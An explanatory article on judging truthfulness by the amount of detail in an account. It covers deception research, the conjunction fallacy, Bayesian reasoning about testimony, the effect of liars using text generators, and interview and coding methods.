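# Judging truthfulness by the amount of detail, and how invented detail defeats the judgement

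## What the detailedness heuristic is and why it might work

The detailedness heuristic is a rule for judging whether an account of events is honest. The judge considers only how much detail the account contains, and takes more detail as a sign of truth. Detailedness means how fully an account describes people, places, actions, objects, events and times, and how complete and concrete it seems. Research on lying has long found that truthful accounts are, on average, somewhat more detailed than false ones. The idea that a judge should rely on this difference alone is newer, and comes from experiments that psychologists in the Netherlands published in 2023.

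Suppose that two people describe the same afternoon. One of them says:

> I went into town after lunch, did some shopping, had coffee with a friend and was home by six.

The other says:

> I took the tram in after lunch and got off a stop early because they'd dug up the bridge. I bought a lamp, the last one in the shop, so I got the display model without a box. Then I stood at the north door of the station for twenty minutes while Ana waited at the south one. We had coffee at the place with the green awning and she paid. It was raining by then, so I carried the lamp home under my coat, and I was in by six.

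Both accounts describe a trip into town, a purchase, coffee with a friend and a return home by six. Most people would probably find the second, longer account easier to believe. Both are invented, but nothing in the wording of the longer one shows that.

### A tendency and a rule

People tend to believe detailed accounts more readily, even when nobody has told them to look for detail. Much of the evidence comes from *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011), which pooled studies that recorded both how speakers behaved and which speakers observers took for liars. It examined 66 cues, which are features of an account or its teller that may differ between lies and truths. The number of details had a correlation of −0.37 with being judged deceptive, so observers were less inclined to suspect speakers who gave more detail. (A correlation of 0 would mean no connection, and −1 a perfect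 inverse one.) The correlation with actual lying was weaker, at −0.20 in the earlier review that Hartwig and Bond used for comparison. Detail is therefore some guide to truthfulness, though people may rely on it more than they should.

A correlation cannot show that detail itself persuades people, since a speaker who gives more detail may also sound surer of the facts. Experiments that vary the detail are better evidence. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) had mock jurors read a civil case about a car and a pedestrian, with conflicting accounts from the two parties. The relative detail of the two sides affected both whom the jurors found credible and how they divided the blame. However, the effect is unreliable. In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Brad Bell reports four later studies in which minor details had no statistically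 significant effect on judgements of honesty.

People do not seem to be aware of how they judge truthfulness. When asked how they recognise a liar, they usually mention averted gaze. It was the most common answer in 51 of 58 countries in a survey that Hartwig and Bond cite. Yet eye contact correlated at only −0.15 with the judgements observers actually made.

In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) turned reliance on detail into a deliberate rule and tested it in nine studies. The judge rates how detailed the account is, for instance from 0 to 10, and ignores every other impression, including gaze, tone and plausibility. A cut-off can then turn the rating into a verdict; in their studies, a rating of six or more meant "truthful". The rule is a heuristic because it deliberately leaves out most of the available information. Strictly,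 "detailedness heuristic" refers to this rule, not to the habit of relying on detail.

The habit and the rule can lead to different verdicts when impressions conflict. Someone with only the habit can notice that a story is full of detail and still reject it because the speaker seems shifty. Someone following the rule would have to ignore the shiftiness. Verschuere and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated statements on 11 cues before giving a verdict. The raters correctly scored the true statements as richer in detail, but the other ten cues obscured this difference, and their verdicts were no better than guessing.

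### The problem the rule answers

People without training or aids judge truthfulness only slightly better than chance. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, none of whom had training, equipment or instructions about what to look for. They were correct 54% of the time on average. Guessing would give 50%, because experimenters ordinarily present equal numbers of lies and truths. The judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, which suggests a general tendency to believe. Hartwig and Bond note that people who assess credibility for a living did no better than anyone else.

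The cues are part of the trouble. Researchers compare them using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from its group's average. In half of the 72 interviews whose transcripts Verschuere and colleagues used, students described a real search for a woman called Michelle at a bus stop; in the other half, students falsely claimed to have made the search. Trained coders counted an average of 38.1 details in the truthful interviews and 25.7 in the false ones. The standard deviation was about 12.8, so d is 12.4 divided by 12.8, or 0.96 with the unrounded figures.

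That is a large gap, and few cues come near it. A 2003 review by Bella DePaulo and colleagues found a median d of 0.10 across 88 behavioural cues. Verschuere and colleagues point out that liars and truth-tellers overlap by 96% at that effect size.

Another measure of separation, the AUC ("area under the curve"), is the chance that a randomly chosen truth gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. An AUC of 0.50 is no better than guessing. If three truths score 8, 6 and 4 for detail and three lies score 7, 3 and 2, the truth scores higher in seven of the nine possible truth-lie pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a d of 0.96 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75, and the median cue's d of 0.10 to about 0.53.

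People judge truthfulness poorly, perhaps because they attend to the wrong cues, or perhaps because the right cues are too faint to help. Hartwig and Bond tested these explanations against each other and strongly favoured the second. They found that observers are swayed by largely the same cues that accompany real lying. They concluded that teaching people what to look for would achieve less than finding ways to make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently.

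Verschuere and colleagues argue that judges do better with fewer cues. A long list inevitably includes weak cues, people struggle to combine cues that point in different directions, and a formula fitted to many cues tends to pick up chance patterns in the cases used to build it. Training has mostly used long lists. One system requires three weeks of instruction in 52 cues, and a US airport programme that cost $900 million had staff watch for 92. In other fields, short lists have worked well. Two facts, age and criminal record, predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm that used 137.

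Both positions could be right. If observers already give detail roughly the weight it deserves but also rely on a dozen worthless impressions, ignoring those impressions would improve their judgements without their learning anything new. Their accuracy would then be limited by how well detail alone separates truths from lies.

Researchers disagree about how strong that cue is. Timothy Levine, a critic of lie detection by cues, grants that the number of details is probably the best-documented cue, but doubts its practical use. Luke's simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) indicate that small studies, and the tendency of journals to publish positive results, may have greatly inflated many of the published effects for cues to deception. The figures for detail come from the same literature, so they may be inflated too.

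### Why liars might say less

Research on memory gives one reason to expect a difference. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed a theory of reality monitoring, the process by which people distinguish memories of things they perceived from memories of things they imagined. *Qualities of the Unreal* (Schooler et al., 1986) summarises the theory as predicting that memories of perceived events contain more sensory detail and more information about place and time, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a 2022 review, gives the example of a person who reasons that they must have had a coat on because the night was so cold. In the longer account of the afternoon, the twenty minutes, the two doors and the green awning are all perceptual details.

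Applying reality monitoring to lies requires the further assumption that a liar's story resembles an imagined memory. Johnson and Raye were explaining how people distinguish their own real memories from imagined ones, including when they are honestly mistaken. Nahari and Nisin (2019), in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, object that a liar knows the event did not happen and can deliberately add sights and times. Reality monitoring therefore describes the material a liar has to work with but doesn't predict how the liar will use it.

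The other reason is practical. If the longer account is a lie, its teller has to remember the lamp, the missing box and who paid for the coffee, and give the same answers next week. Someone may also phone Ana or check whether the bridge was open. According to Brennen and Magnussen (2022) in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, every added element is something the liar never properly committed to memory and a possible source of contradiction or exposure. A truth-teller can simply search memory and report what is there. The liar also has little attention to spare. According to *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview*, a liar must invent something plausible, keep track of it and suppress the truth, while monitoring both their own reactions and the listener's.

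Giving few details is also risky, and liars know that a detailed story sounds honest. Nahari and Nisin call this the liars' dilemma, since detail makes a good impression but can also lead to discovery. One way out is to add details that nobody could check, such as how the coffee tasted. A judge who only counts details would give that as much credit as the name of a witness.

These reasons are not equally strong. Having little memory to draw on handicaps even a liar who wants to sound detailed, although imagination or preparation can partly make up for this. The fear of exposure lasts only while the liar expects somebody to check. A liar who learns that the judge rewards detail has a new motive to supply it, and a language model can write as much of it as anyone asks for. The heuristic works to the extent that liars hold back detail, but using it does not make them do so.

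### The older expert method

Experts were scoring detail long before anyone proposed relying on it alone. In Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a trained evaluator checks a statement for 19 features that are supposed to mark real experience. These include quantity of detail, admitting a lack of memory, pardoning the perpetrator, and unexpected complications, like Ana at the wrong door. Brennen and Magnussen describe it as the most widely used method of detecting lies in the world, and courts in many countries admit it, but they are critical of its accuracy. Studies tend to put it at around 70%, but that figure partly reflects the best separation that statistical analysis could get from the scores, and human evaluators may manage only about 58%. A threshold that caught 95% of lies would also misclassify 75% of true statements as lies, and one that misclassified only 1% of true statements would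 catch fewer than 9% of lies.

### From an average difference to a single account

Cohen's d and the AUC describe groups, but a person judging one account needs to know how much the evidence should change their opinion. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if the account is true by its probability if the account is a lie. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence should not change their opinion at all. In Bond and DePaulo's averages, unguided judges believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so the likelihood ratio of being believed is 61 divided by 53, or about 1.15. Learning that such a judge believed a story should hardly change anyone's mind about it.

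The conclusion also depends on the base rate, the share of lies among all the accounts being judged. If 500 of 1,000 insurance claims are lies, judges with the average error rates would accuse 235 liars and 195 honest claimants, so about 55% of their accusations would be right. If only 100 of the claims are lies, the same judges would accuse 47 liars and 351 honest claimants, and about 12% of their accusations would be right. When one claim in ten is a lie, an accusation is more likely right than wrong only if the evidence behind it is more than nine times as probable from a liar as from an honest person. Criteria-Based Content Analysis at its strict setting falls just short of that ratio, catching under 9% of lies while condemning 1% of truths.

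## Why added detail makes an account seem true, and when it should

Every detail a speaker adds to a story is one more thing that could be false. The longer account of the afternoon in town is true only if someone dug up the bridge, the lamp was the last in the shop, and Ana waited at the south door. The shorter account could be true of thousands of other afternoons. As a set of claims, a detailed account is therefore less likely to be entirely true than a bare one, yet people tend to find it easier to believe. Sometimes they are right to, because detail can also be evidence about the speaker.

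### The conjunction rule

The relevant principle is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), where P stands for probability. Whenever A and B both happen, A happens, so the two together cannot be more probable than A. This holds whether or not A and B are related. If there is a 5% chance that a particular shopper bought a lamp, the chance that the shopper bought one and carried it home in the rain is at most 5%.

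The less likely a detail is given the rest of the account, the more it lowers the probability that the whole account is true, because P(A and B) equals P(A) multiplied by the probability of B given A. Many small reductions also add up. If an honest speaker gets each detail right 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent, ten details will all be right only about 60% of the time, so a rich account with a mistake in it may well come from an honest person.

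### When the richer description seems more probable

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people break the rule that adding a detail to a claim cannot make it more probable. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

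The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out in several ways. They had 119 other students rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. They reworded the plain option to describe a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, and 57% of 75 students still made the error. When they asked people which statement they would rather bet on, 56% picked the feminist bank teller. The rate fell well below half only among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% of whom still made the error.

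Expertise in the subject gave little protection either. Practising doctors read about a patient with a blood clot in the lung and ranked possible symptoms by probability. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such patients, and shortness of breath is typical. Across this and similar problems, doctors ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone 91% of the time.

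The forecasting experiments are closer to the problem of judging an account, because the added detail helps tell a story. Tversky and Kahneman gave some people an outcome and others the same outcome with a possible cause. They gave the flood problem to 245 students in April 1982, and the other problems to 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress that July.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Average estimate, outcome alone | Average estimate, outcome and cause |
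|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | A Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

(The averages are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very high estimates.) The estimates with a cause should have been lower in every row. Instead, forecasters who read about an invasion of Poland thought a diplomatic break more than three times as likely as those who were free to imagine any cause.

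Tversky and Kahneman propose that people judge probability by how well a description fits, or how naturally one event would lead to another. An added detail makes an account seem more probable only if it fits. When they left out the sketch of Linda and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everybody obeyed the conjunction rule. In another problem, 58% of students thought that a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the corresponding error.

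A motive can be especially persuasive. In one problem, students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked the likelihood of several conclusions the police might reach. One group's list included the possibility that he had killed an employee, and 23% of them thought this likelier than that he was a drug addict. Another group's list said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% thought this likelier than drug addiction. He could have killed the employee for many other reasons, so the version with a motive was less probable than the version without one. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a motive works best when it is reasonable and fairly likely but does not come to mind unprompted. A lawyer who adds a guessed motive can therefore make a case more persuasive but less likely to be right.

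Another possible explanation is that people value informative statements as well as safe ones. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be correct. Tversky and Kahneman accept that this preference could make the conjunction rule harder to appreciate, but point out that it doesn't explain why people would bet on the less probable statement.

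Alternatively, people may reverse the question and report that Linda's personality is more probable if she is a feminist bank teller than if she is any bank teller, which might be true. This could explain the Linda problem, but it cannot explain one about tennis. In 1980 Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that the champion Björn Borg would reach the next Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. Reversing this question would mean judging how probable it is that Borg reached the final given the result of that final, which makes no sense.

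Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce errors, so the error rates should not be taken as a measure of everyday reasoning. The rates also depended heavily on wording. In the heart-attack problem, 65% of students made the error when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. More importantly, the problems differ from judging an account because respondents had to estimate how likely something was, without a witness whose honesty they could assess.

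### Detail as evidence about the speaker

A listener learns both what a speaker claims and that the speaker chose to claim it. That choice can change how much the listener trusts the speaker, and with it the probability of everything the speaker has said. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann used this idea in 2003 to defend the conjunction fallacy mathematically. Jarvstad and Hahn (2009), in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*, set out the model and tested it experimentally for the first time.

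In the model, a source is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source makes a claim if it is true and stays silent if it is false. An unreliable source in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to make the claim. Suppose a listener thinks the two kinds of source are equally likely, and that two unrelated claims have a 90% and a 20% chance of being true. Before anyone speaks, the chance that both are true is 18%.

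Suppose the listener hears only the unlikely claim. A reliable source would make it 20% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time, so the probability that the source is reliable falls from 50% to 29%, and the claim has a 43% chance of being true. If the listener hears both claims, a reliable source would make both 18% of the time and an unreliable one 25% of the time. The source then has a 42% chance of being reliable, and there is a 52% chance that both claims are true. The fuller report is more likely to be true than the shorter one, even though it adds a claim that could be wrong.

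This does not break the conjunction rule, because the 43% and the 52% rest on different evidence. After hearing both claims, the listener should give the unlikely one a probability of 53.5%, still slightly higher than the 52.3% for the pair. The likely claim makes the source more credible, which makes the unlikely claim more probable.

The result depends on how an unreliable source behaves, because an extra detail helps only if such a source would have been less likely than a reliable one to provide it. A coin-tosser leaves out the likely claim half the time, so hearing it suggests that the source is reliable. A competent liar would include it, knowing that it sounds plausible. If unreliable sources make the likely claim 90% of the time, as often as reliable ones do, hearing it is no evidence about whether the source is reliable. The probability that both claims are true is then 41%, lower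 than the 43% for the unlikely claim on its own.

Even where the defence is sound, it may not describe how people reason. Jarvstad and Hahn tested it on 60 students using a sketch of Bill, an unimaginative man who was good at mathematics. Under the model, adding another likely statement to the usual pair should produce more conjunction fallacies, and adding an unlikely one should produce fewer. In groups of 20, 12 students committed the fallacy on the usual pair, 12 with the extra likely statement and nine with the extra unlikely one. The differences were not statistically significant. The test was weak because the groups were small and the students did not consider the supposedly likely addition especially likely. However, averaging each student's ratings of the separate statements correctly predicted who would commit the fallacy 62% of the time, against 50% for the model.

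*Source reliability and the conjunction fallacy* (Jarvstad and Hahn, 2011) reports three experiments with a similar outcome. Adding statements did not change the rate of the fallacy in the way the model predicted, and people did not commit it more often when the statements came from reliable sources. Participants could work out how reliable a source was from how likely its statements were, but they apparently did not do so when answering the standard problems. It can be reasonable to trust a speaker more because of detail, but this is probably not why most people think Linda is a feminist bank teller.

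### Why a very specific report can be believable

In his essay on miracles, the philosopher David Hume argued that testimony loses force as the event it describes becomes more unusual. If this applied to every improbable event, we would have little reason to believe any long story, because the exact combination of events in it, such as the lamp without a box, the wrong door and the green awning, is always extremely improbable.

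Richard Price, who had published Thomas Bayes's work on probability, replied to Hume in *Four Dissertations*, which *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) dates to 1767. Price pointed out that people rightly believe reports of very improbable things all the time. For example, the chance of any particular lottery draw is minute, but an ordinary report of the result is enough to convince people.

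In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman works through Laplace's analysis of this kind of case. Imagine a lottery with 1,000 tickets and a witness who is wrong about the winner one time in ten. She announces that ticket 79 has won. Her report is false only if she has made a mistake and also happened to say "79". That is less likely than a mistake alone, so we can't judge the report by comparing her 10% error rate with ticket 79's 0.1% chance of winning.

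In a million draws, ticket 79 wins about 1,000 times, and she reports this correctly 900 times. Other tickets win the remaining 999,000 draws, and she reports 99,900 of those wrongly. If she has no preference among the 999 wrong numbers, she will say "79" in about 100 of those errors. She therefore announces ticket 79 about 1,000 times, and 900 of those announcements are true. Her report is 90% likely to be right, and that likelihood would be the same with a million tickets.

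Real reports can work the same way. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, gives the example of a BBC radio announcement that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the 1967 Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. Even if one such announcement in 20 contained a mistake, listeners were right to believe this one, because if a favourite had won an uneventful race, an announcer who got the result wrong would hardly ever have come up with that horse and that accident.

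The reasoning fails if something draws the speaker towards one particular falsehood. Suppose the lottery witness has bet on ticket 79 and names it whenever she misreports another winner. Over a million draws, she will announce ticket 79 correctly 900 times and falsely 99,900 times, so the chance that she is telling the truth when she names it is 1 in 112. Earman gets the same figure for an honest witness who sees one ball drawn from an urn containing one white ball and 999 black ones, and who mistakes the colour one time in ten. If she says the ball was white, she is almost certainly wrong, because the ball is usually black and white is the only colour she can mistake it for.

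Price thought that a witness who errs one time in ten would be right nine times in ten when reporting the draw of a black ball, even if it was the only one in a heap with 99 white balls. The correct figure is one in twelve. He did see that people might be tempted to lie about improbable events, so he excluded lying from his calculation.

Millican suggests comparing the probability of the event with the probability that someone would give this report if the event had not happened. For the colour of an awning, both are small. The awning might have been any of many colours, and a liar might have chosen any of many, so "green" is no reason for suspicion. The time in an alibi is different, because a suspect guilty of a burglary at ten past nine has good reason to claim to have been somewhere else at that time, just as the witness with a bet has good reason to say "79".

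Ten details from one person are not equivalent to ten independent witnesses, because someone prepared to invent one detail can usually invent the other nine. Earman shows how powerful independent witnesses can be. If each is twice as likely to report an event when it happened as when it did not, ten of them multiply the odds that it happened by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Millican raises a similar worry about the independence of witnesses to religious miracles, who may have colluded or been subject to the same influences.

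### How much a rich account should change the odds

The likelihood ratio brings these considerations together. Call an account "rich" if it passes some agreed level of detail, and call it "true" if the speaker is honestly describing what happened. A vertical bar means "given", so P(rich | lie) is the probability of a rich account given that the speaker is lying. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of each possibility once the judge has seen a rich account:

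P(true | rich) = P(true) × P(rich | true) / P(rich)

P(lie | rich) = P(lie) × P(rich | lie) / P(rich)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(rich), which leaves:

**odds of truth after the account = prior odds × P(rich | true) / P(rich | lie)**

The prior odds are the odds that the account is true before the judge considers its detail. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often honest speakers produce accounts of this kind with how often liars do. The formula has no term for the improbability of the particular events in the story.

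Suppose the prior odds are even, and 60% of honest speakers and 30% of liars give rich accounts. (These figures are illustrative; measured ones are in "How accurate a verdict based on detail is".) The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2, so the odds that a rich account is true are two to one, a probability of 67%. The table shows what happens if liars get better at supplying detail while honest speakers do not change.

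| Liars who give rich accounts | Likelihood ratio of a rich account | Chance that a rich account is true | Chance that a plain account is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 | 67% | 36% |
| 60% | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 0.8 | 44% | 62% |

When 60% of liars give rich accounts, detail has no value as evidence. At 75%, it counts against the speaker, and a judge would do better to trust the plain accounts. An honest person's statement could be word for word the same in all three rows, yet it deserves less belief as more liars learn to write statements like it.

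The prior odds still matter. If one account in ten is a lie, the prior odds of truth are nine to one, and with the figures in the top row, a rich account is about 95% likely to be true and a plain one about 84%. The judge should be a little more suspicious of the plain account but would be wrong to call it a lie.

### When some liars use a generator

Liars are unlikely to improve all at once. Suppose that a share q of them use a generator, such as a language model, which gives them a rich account 75% of the time. The rest write their own accounts, and 30% of those are rich. The overall probability of a rich account from a liar is:

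P(rich | lie) = 0.75q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.30 + 0.45q

If honest speakers still give rich accounts 60% of the time, detail stops distinguishing them from liars when 0.30 + 0.45q = 0.60, where q is the share of liars who use the generator. This gives q = 2/3. Below that share, a rich account is still evidence of truth, but weaker evidence than before. If a third of liars use the generator, a rich account is 57% likely to be true. Above two-thirds, detail is a sign of lying. A judge who keeps using the old likelihood ratio will put the chance that a rich account is true at 67% throughout, even when all liars use the generator and the correct figure is 44%.

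Honest people may use generators too, perhaps to turn rough notes into a full statement. If a share r of them do, and they also get rich accounts 75% of the time, P(rich | true) rises to 0.60 + 0.15r. Detail then becomes worthless as a cue when q, the share of liars using generators, reaches 2/3 + r/3. For example, if half of honest speakers use generators, detail becomes worthless when five-sixths of liars do.

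If the same share of honest speakers and liars use the generator, a rich account is still evidence of honesty until everyone uses it. When two-thirds of each group use it, 70% of honest speakers and 60% of liars give rich accounts, and a rich account is 54% likely to be true. Once everyone uses it, 75% of each group give rich accounts, so the amount of detail no longer helps to tell them apart. In this case, honest speakers' use of the generator keeps detail from becoming a sign of lying, but detail still loses its value as evidence.

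In the meantime, honest people who write their own plain accounts may look more like liars than before. If every honest speaker used the generator and no liar did, a rich account would be 71% likely to be true, and the chance that a plain one was true would fall from 36% to 26%.

The calculation also assumes that an honest speaker's account remains true after passing through the generator. If the generator fills gaps with invented details and the speaker does not notice, the speaker may be honest about the main event and wrong about much else. By the conjunction rule, each addition makes it less likely that the whole account is correct. Details that liars cannot obtain so easily, such as a payment that a bank can confirm, would help the judge. The section "Checking details instead of counting them" covers these.

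### What trivial detail does to jurors

By the same reasoning, an irrelevant detail in a witness's testimony should influence a juror only if accurate or honest witnesses mention such details more often than other witnesses do. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people sometimes assume this without good reason.

The second experiment Bell and Loftus reported in 1988 used a robbery and murder case in which eyewitnesses for the two sides contradicted each other. More detail from the prosecution's eyewitness affected how credible the jurors found the eyewitnesses and whether they thought the defendant guilty. Some jurors explained that a witness who gave more detail must have a better memory for both the trivial details and the culprit.

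Bell and Loftus examined this inference more closely in *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom* (1989). According to Bell's summary, one experiment varied how precisely the prosecution's eyewitness described shop items that a customer had dropped before the crime. The items had nothing to do with the crime, but describing them in detail influenced judgements of guilt.

In the other experiment, the defence's eyewitness testified that the defendant was not the culprit. Depending on the version, she said that the culprit had dropped "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". In some versions, the prosecution's eyewitness admitted that she could not remember the items. In those versions, 47% of jurors voted to convict if the defence's eyewitness had been vague, and 6% if she had named the sweets and the drink. When nobody asked the prosecution's eyewitness about the items,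 the detail had no statistically significant effect on judgements of guilt.

The jurors seem to have treated the dropped items as a memory test that one witness passed and the other failed. They also thought the more detailed witness remembered the culprit's face better, which may be backwards. Bell cites a 1981 study by Gary Wells and Michael Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately. Perhaps a witness who is looking at the sweets is not looking at the face. If the finding holds more generally, accurate memory for such details has a likelihood ratio below 1 as evidence of a correct identification, so it should make jurors less confident in the identification.

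Detail has been less persuasive when people were judging whether someone was honest. The four studies mentioned earlier, which Bell and Jones published in 1994, found no significant effect, though this does not show that there is none. Trivial details may mainly persuade people that a witness remembers well, and may affect judgements of honesty only when something else has put the witness's memory in doubt.

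## Obtaining an account and rating its detail

The first step is to get a long account in the speaker's own words, so that the speaker has a proper chance to give detail. If someone answers "Did you go into town?" with "Yes", the judge has no detail to rate, whether the answer is honest or false.

### Letting the speaker talk

The usual method is open free recall. The interviewer asks for everything the person remembers, in as much detail as possible, and does not interrupt. Verschuere and colleagues used this method in the sixth of their nine studies. Interviewers asked students to describe the last half-hour and encouraged them to talk for ten minutes. The interviewers could nod or say "OK". If a student still had nothing more to say, the interviewer asked what proved that the student was telling the truth.

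According to *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* (Vrij, Fisher and Leal, 2022), interviewers in practice typically let the person give a first account and then ask many questions that get short answers. Some interviewers have very little time, some face a person who does not want to talk, and others are too keen to ask specific questions. Vrij and his co-authors often struggle to give useful advice when practitioners show them transcripts of such interviews.

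Short questions spoil the measure because the interviewer, not the speaker, decides what to mention. Almost anyone, honest or not, will answer "What colour was the awning?" with a colour. The heuristic depends on liars volunteering less detail, and they have less opportunity to hold back if the interviewer asks for each item. The total also depends on how many questions the interviewer asks.

This effect can be large even when the questions are open. In *The Segmented Interview*, Deeb, Vrij and colleagues (2025) sent 40 people to a shop to look for a mango hand cream. Another 40 stole an envelope of money and falsely claimed to have visited the shop. After a free account, interviewers asked some people one open question about each activity they had mentioned. They asked the others four, about the way there, what the person did, the place and the way back. The table gives the average number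 of details about the real or claimed shop visit.

| | One question per activity | Four questions per activity |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers | 28.2 | 60.4 |
| Liars | 23.5 | 50.4 |

Truth-tellers gave somewhat more detail than liars whether interviewers asked one question per activity or four, although the differences were not statistically significant. But liars who were asked four questions per activity gave far more detail than truth-tellers who were asked one. The amount of detail in two accounts is therefore comparable only if the interviewers prompted both speakers to a similar extent.

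### Aids to recall

Even honest people leave a lot out of their accounts. In *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool*, Vrij, Leal and Fisher (2018) give two reasons: people cannot recall everything at the first attempt, and they do not know how much detail the listener wants. A colleague who asks about the weekend expects a sentence or two, and interviewees may not realise how much more an interviewer expects.

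A model statement deals with the second problem. The interviewer plays a recording of somebody describing an unrelated event in great detail, then asks the interviewee for another account in similar detail. Vrij and his co-authors use a 734-word description of a Formula 2 motor race. They recommend a real experience, because invented ones sound less realistic, and an unusual one, so that liars cannot copy from it.

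Model statements produce more detail from both liars and truth-tellers. In eight of the first nine studies, the increase was similar in both groups, so total detail separated them no better than it did without a model statement. A judge who keeps the same cut-off after playing a model statement will probably believe more liars.

Sketching may be more useful. The interviewee draws the scene while describing it, which helps them return to it mentally and gives them more time to think. Drawing also suits visual details and forces them to place every person and object somewhere. Someone can say that Ana was at the station without saying which door she was at, but cannot easily draw her there without choosing one. In the only deception experiment that had tested sketching by 2018, it widened the gap between how many new details truth-tellers and liars added. Later results are less clear. *Cultural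 differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching, and timeline methods* cites one study in which sketching led both groups to give more detail about the main event, and another suggesting that it may not help in online interviews.

Interviewers can also ask for the story backwards, starting with the last event. This should be harder for liars, who tend to rehearse a story in the order it supposedly happened. *The devil is in the detail*, by Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, describes a 2008 experiment with 80 mock suspects, half of whom were lying about the theft of £10 from a wallet. Liars spoke more slowly and mentioned fewer sounds than truth-tellers when they told the story backwards, but not when they told it forwards. In Hudson and her co-authors' own interviews with 160 people, truth-tellers gave more detail overall, but there was little sign that telling the story backwards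 made liars inconsistent. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* notes that someone who bases a false alibi on a real memory from another day might find it as easy to tell backwards as an honest person would.

*The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* warns that encouraging people to say more may lead even honest speakers to report things they are unsure of, or details that are wrong. It is therefore sensible to keep the first free account separate from anything the speaker adds later.

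### Counting the details

The most exact way to measure detail is to transcribe the account and count the separate pieces of information in it. *Honesty repeats itself* (Deeb, Vrij and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a speaker who mentions a side road, cannot remember its name and recalls a train station. The passage has 24 words but only four details. Coders count repeated information once, so "walked" counts once in "walked on the beach and then walked home".

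Coders still have to decide what counts as one item. Take this invented statement of 40 words:

> I got to the launderette just after eight. The big dryer at the back was rattling, and a woman in a red coat was folding sheets next to it. I sat by the window for twenty minutes, then walked home.

The table groups details as perceptual (what the speaker saw, heard or felt), spatial or temporal, and shows two ways of counting them.

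| Kind | Details in the statement | Whole phrases | Phrases split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | big dryer rattling; woman in a red coat; folding sheets | 3 | 8 |
| Spatial | to the launderette; at the back; next to it; by the window; home | 5 | 5 |
| Temporal | just after eight; for twenty minutes; then | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 10 | 16 |

The first method treats "a woman in a red coat" as one detail and ignores "then" as a linking word. The second counts the woman, the coat and its colour separately, and does the same with the dryer and the sheets. A scheme that also counts actions would add "got", "sat" and "walked", for a total of 19.

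All three totals are defensible, but a judge must not compare totals from different schemes. Coders who share a scheme can agree well. In the research that Deeb and her co-authors analysed, new coders practised on transcripts and got feedback from an experienced coder until they could work alone. Across eight sets of interviews, the average agreement between two coders was 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

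### Giving a single impression

Raters can instead read or hear the whole account and give its detail a single score. Verschuere and colleagues gave raters a definition of detailedness that included how far an account seemed "complete, concrete, striking or rich in details". Their early studies used a scale from −100 to +100, and later ones used a simpler scale from 0 (not detailed at all) to 10 (very detailed). In the fourth study, rating each transcript took about a minute.

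The instruction does not define a 6, so raters must use their own standard. One person might give the launderette statement a 4 because it is short, and another might give it a 7 because it contains a lot of detail for its length.

Raters' impressions of how detailed an account is broadly agree with counts of its details. In *'We'll Take It from Here'*, Shaw, Vrij and colleagues measured detail both ways in interviews about a mock security meeting. The counts and the ratings, made on a seven-point scale, had a correlation of 0.67, so each measure accounts for about 45% of the variation in the other. Truth-tellers gave more detail than liars on both measures.

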